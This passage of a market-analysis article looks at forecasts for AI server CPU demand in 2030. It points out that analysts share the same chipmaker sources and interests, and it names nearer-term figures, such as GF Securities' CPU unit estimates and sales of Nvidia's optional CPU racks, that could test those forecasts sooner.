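Zafar reports in *NVIDIA's Vera CPUs Set to Outrun Intel and AMD x86 Chips* that GF Securities, a Chinese brokerage, forecasts $211 billion for 2030. Four forecasts fall between $200 and $220 billion, but the forecasts are not independent evidence for one another, because analysts get much of their information from the same few chipmakers. Bank of America interviewed AMD's managers at its own conference in June. AMD, Arm and Nvidia all benefit if investors and suppliers expect a large market, because that expectation supports their share prices and helps them reserve factory capacity. Futurum discloses that it works for many technology companies, including some it writes about.

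### Forecasts that can fail sooner

A forecast for 2030 will be hard to disprove for several years, but a few shorter-term ones will be easier to check. AMD said in November that its server CPU revenue could double in 2027, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). GF Securities expects demand to grow from 3.7 million CPUs in 2026 to 16.3 million in 2028. The 2026 figure probably covers only CPUs for AI, because dividing even the 2025 server CPU market of $26 billion by 3.7 million gives an average price of about $7,000, which is too high for server CPUs as a whole. A 4.4-fold increase in two years would strongly support Haas's argument about total demand.

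Neither forecast would show whether accelerators need more CPUs beside them, because head nodes could account for much of the growth in both. Sales of Nvidia's optional CPU racks would be better evidence. A customer who buys a full group of racks gets 44 CPU cores per GPU without the optional racks and 83 with them. If most customers leave out the optional racks and don't buy other CPU servers instead, Arm's figure of 200 to 240 cores per accelerator will look much too high.
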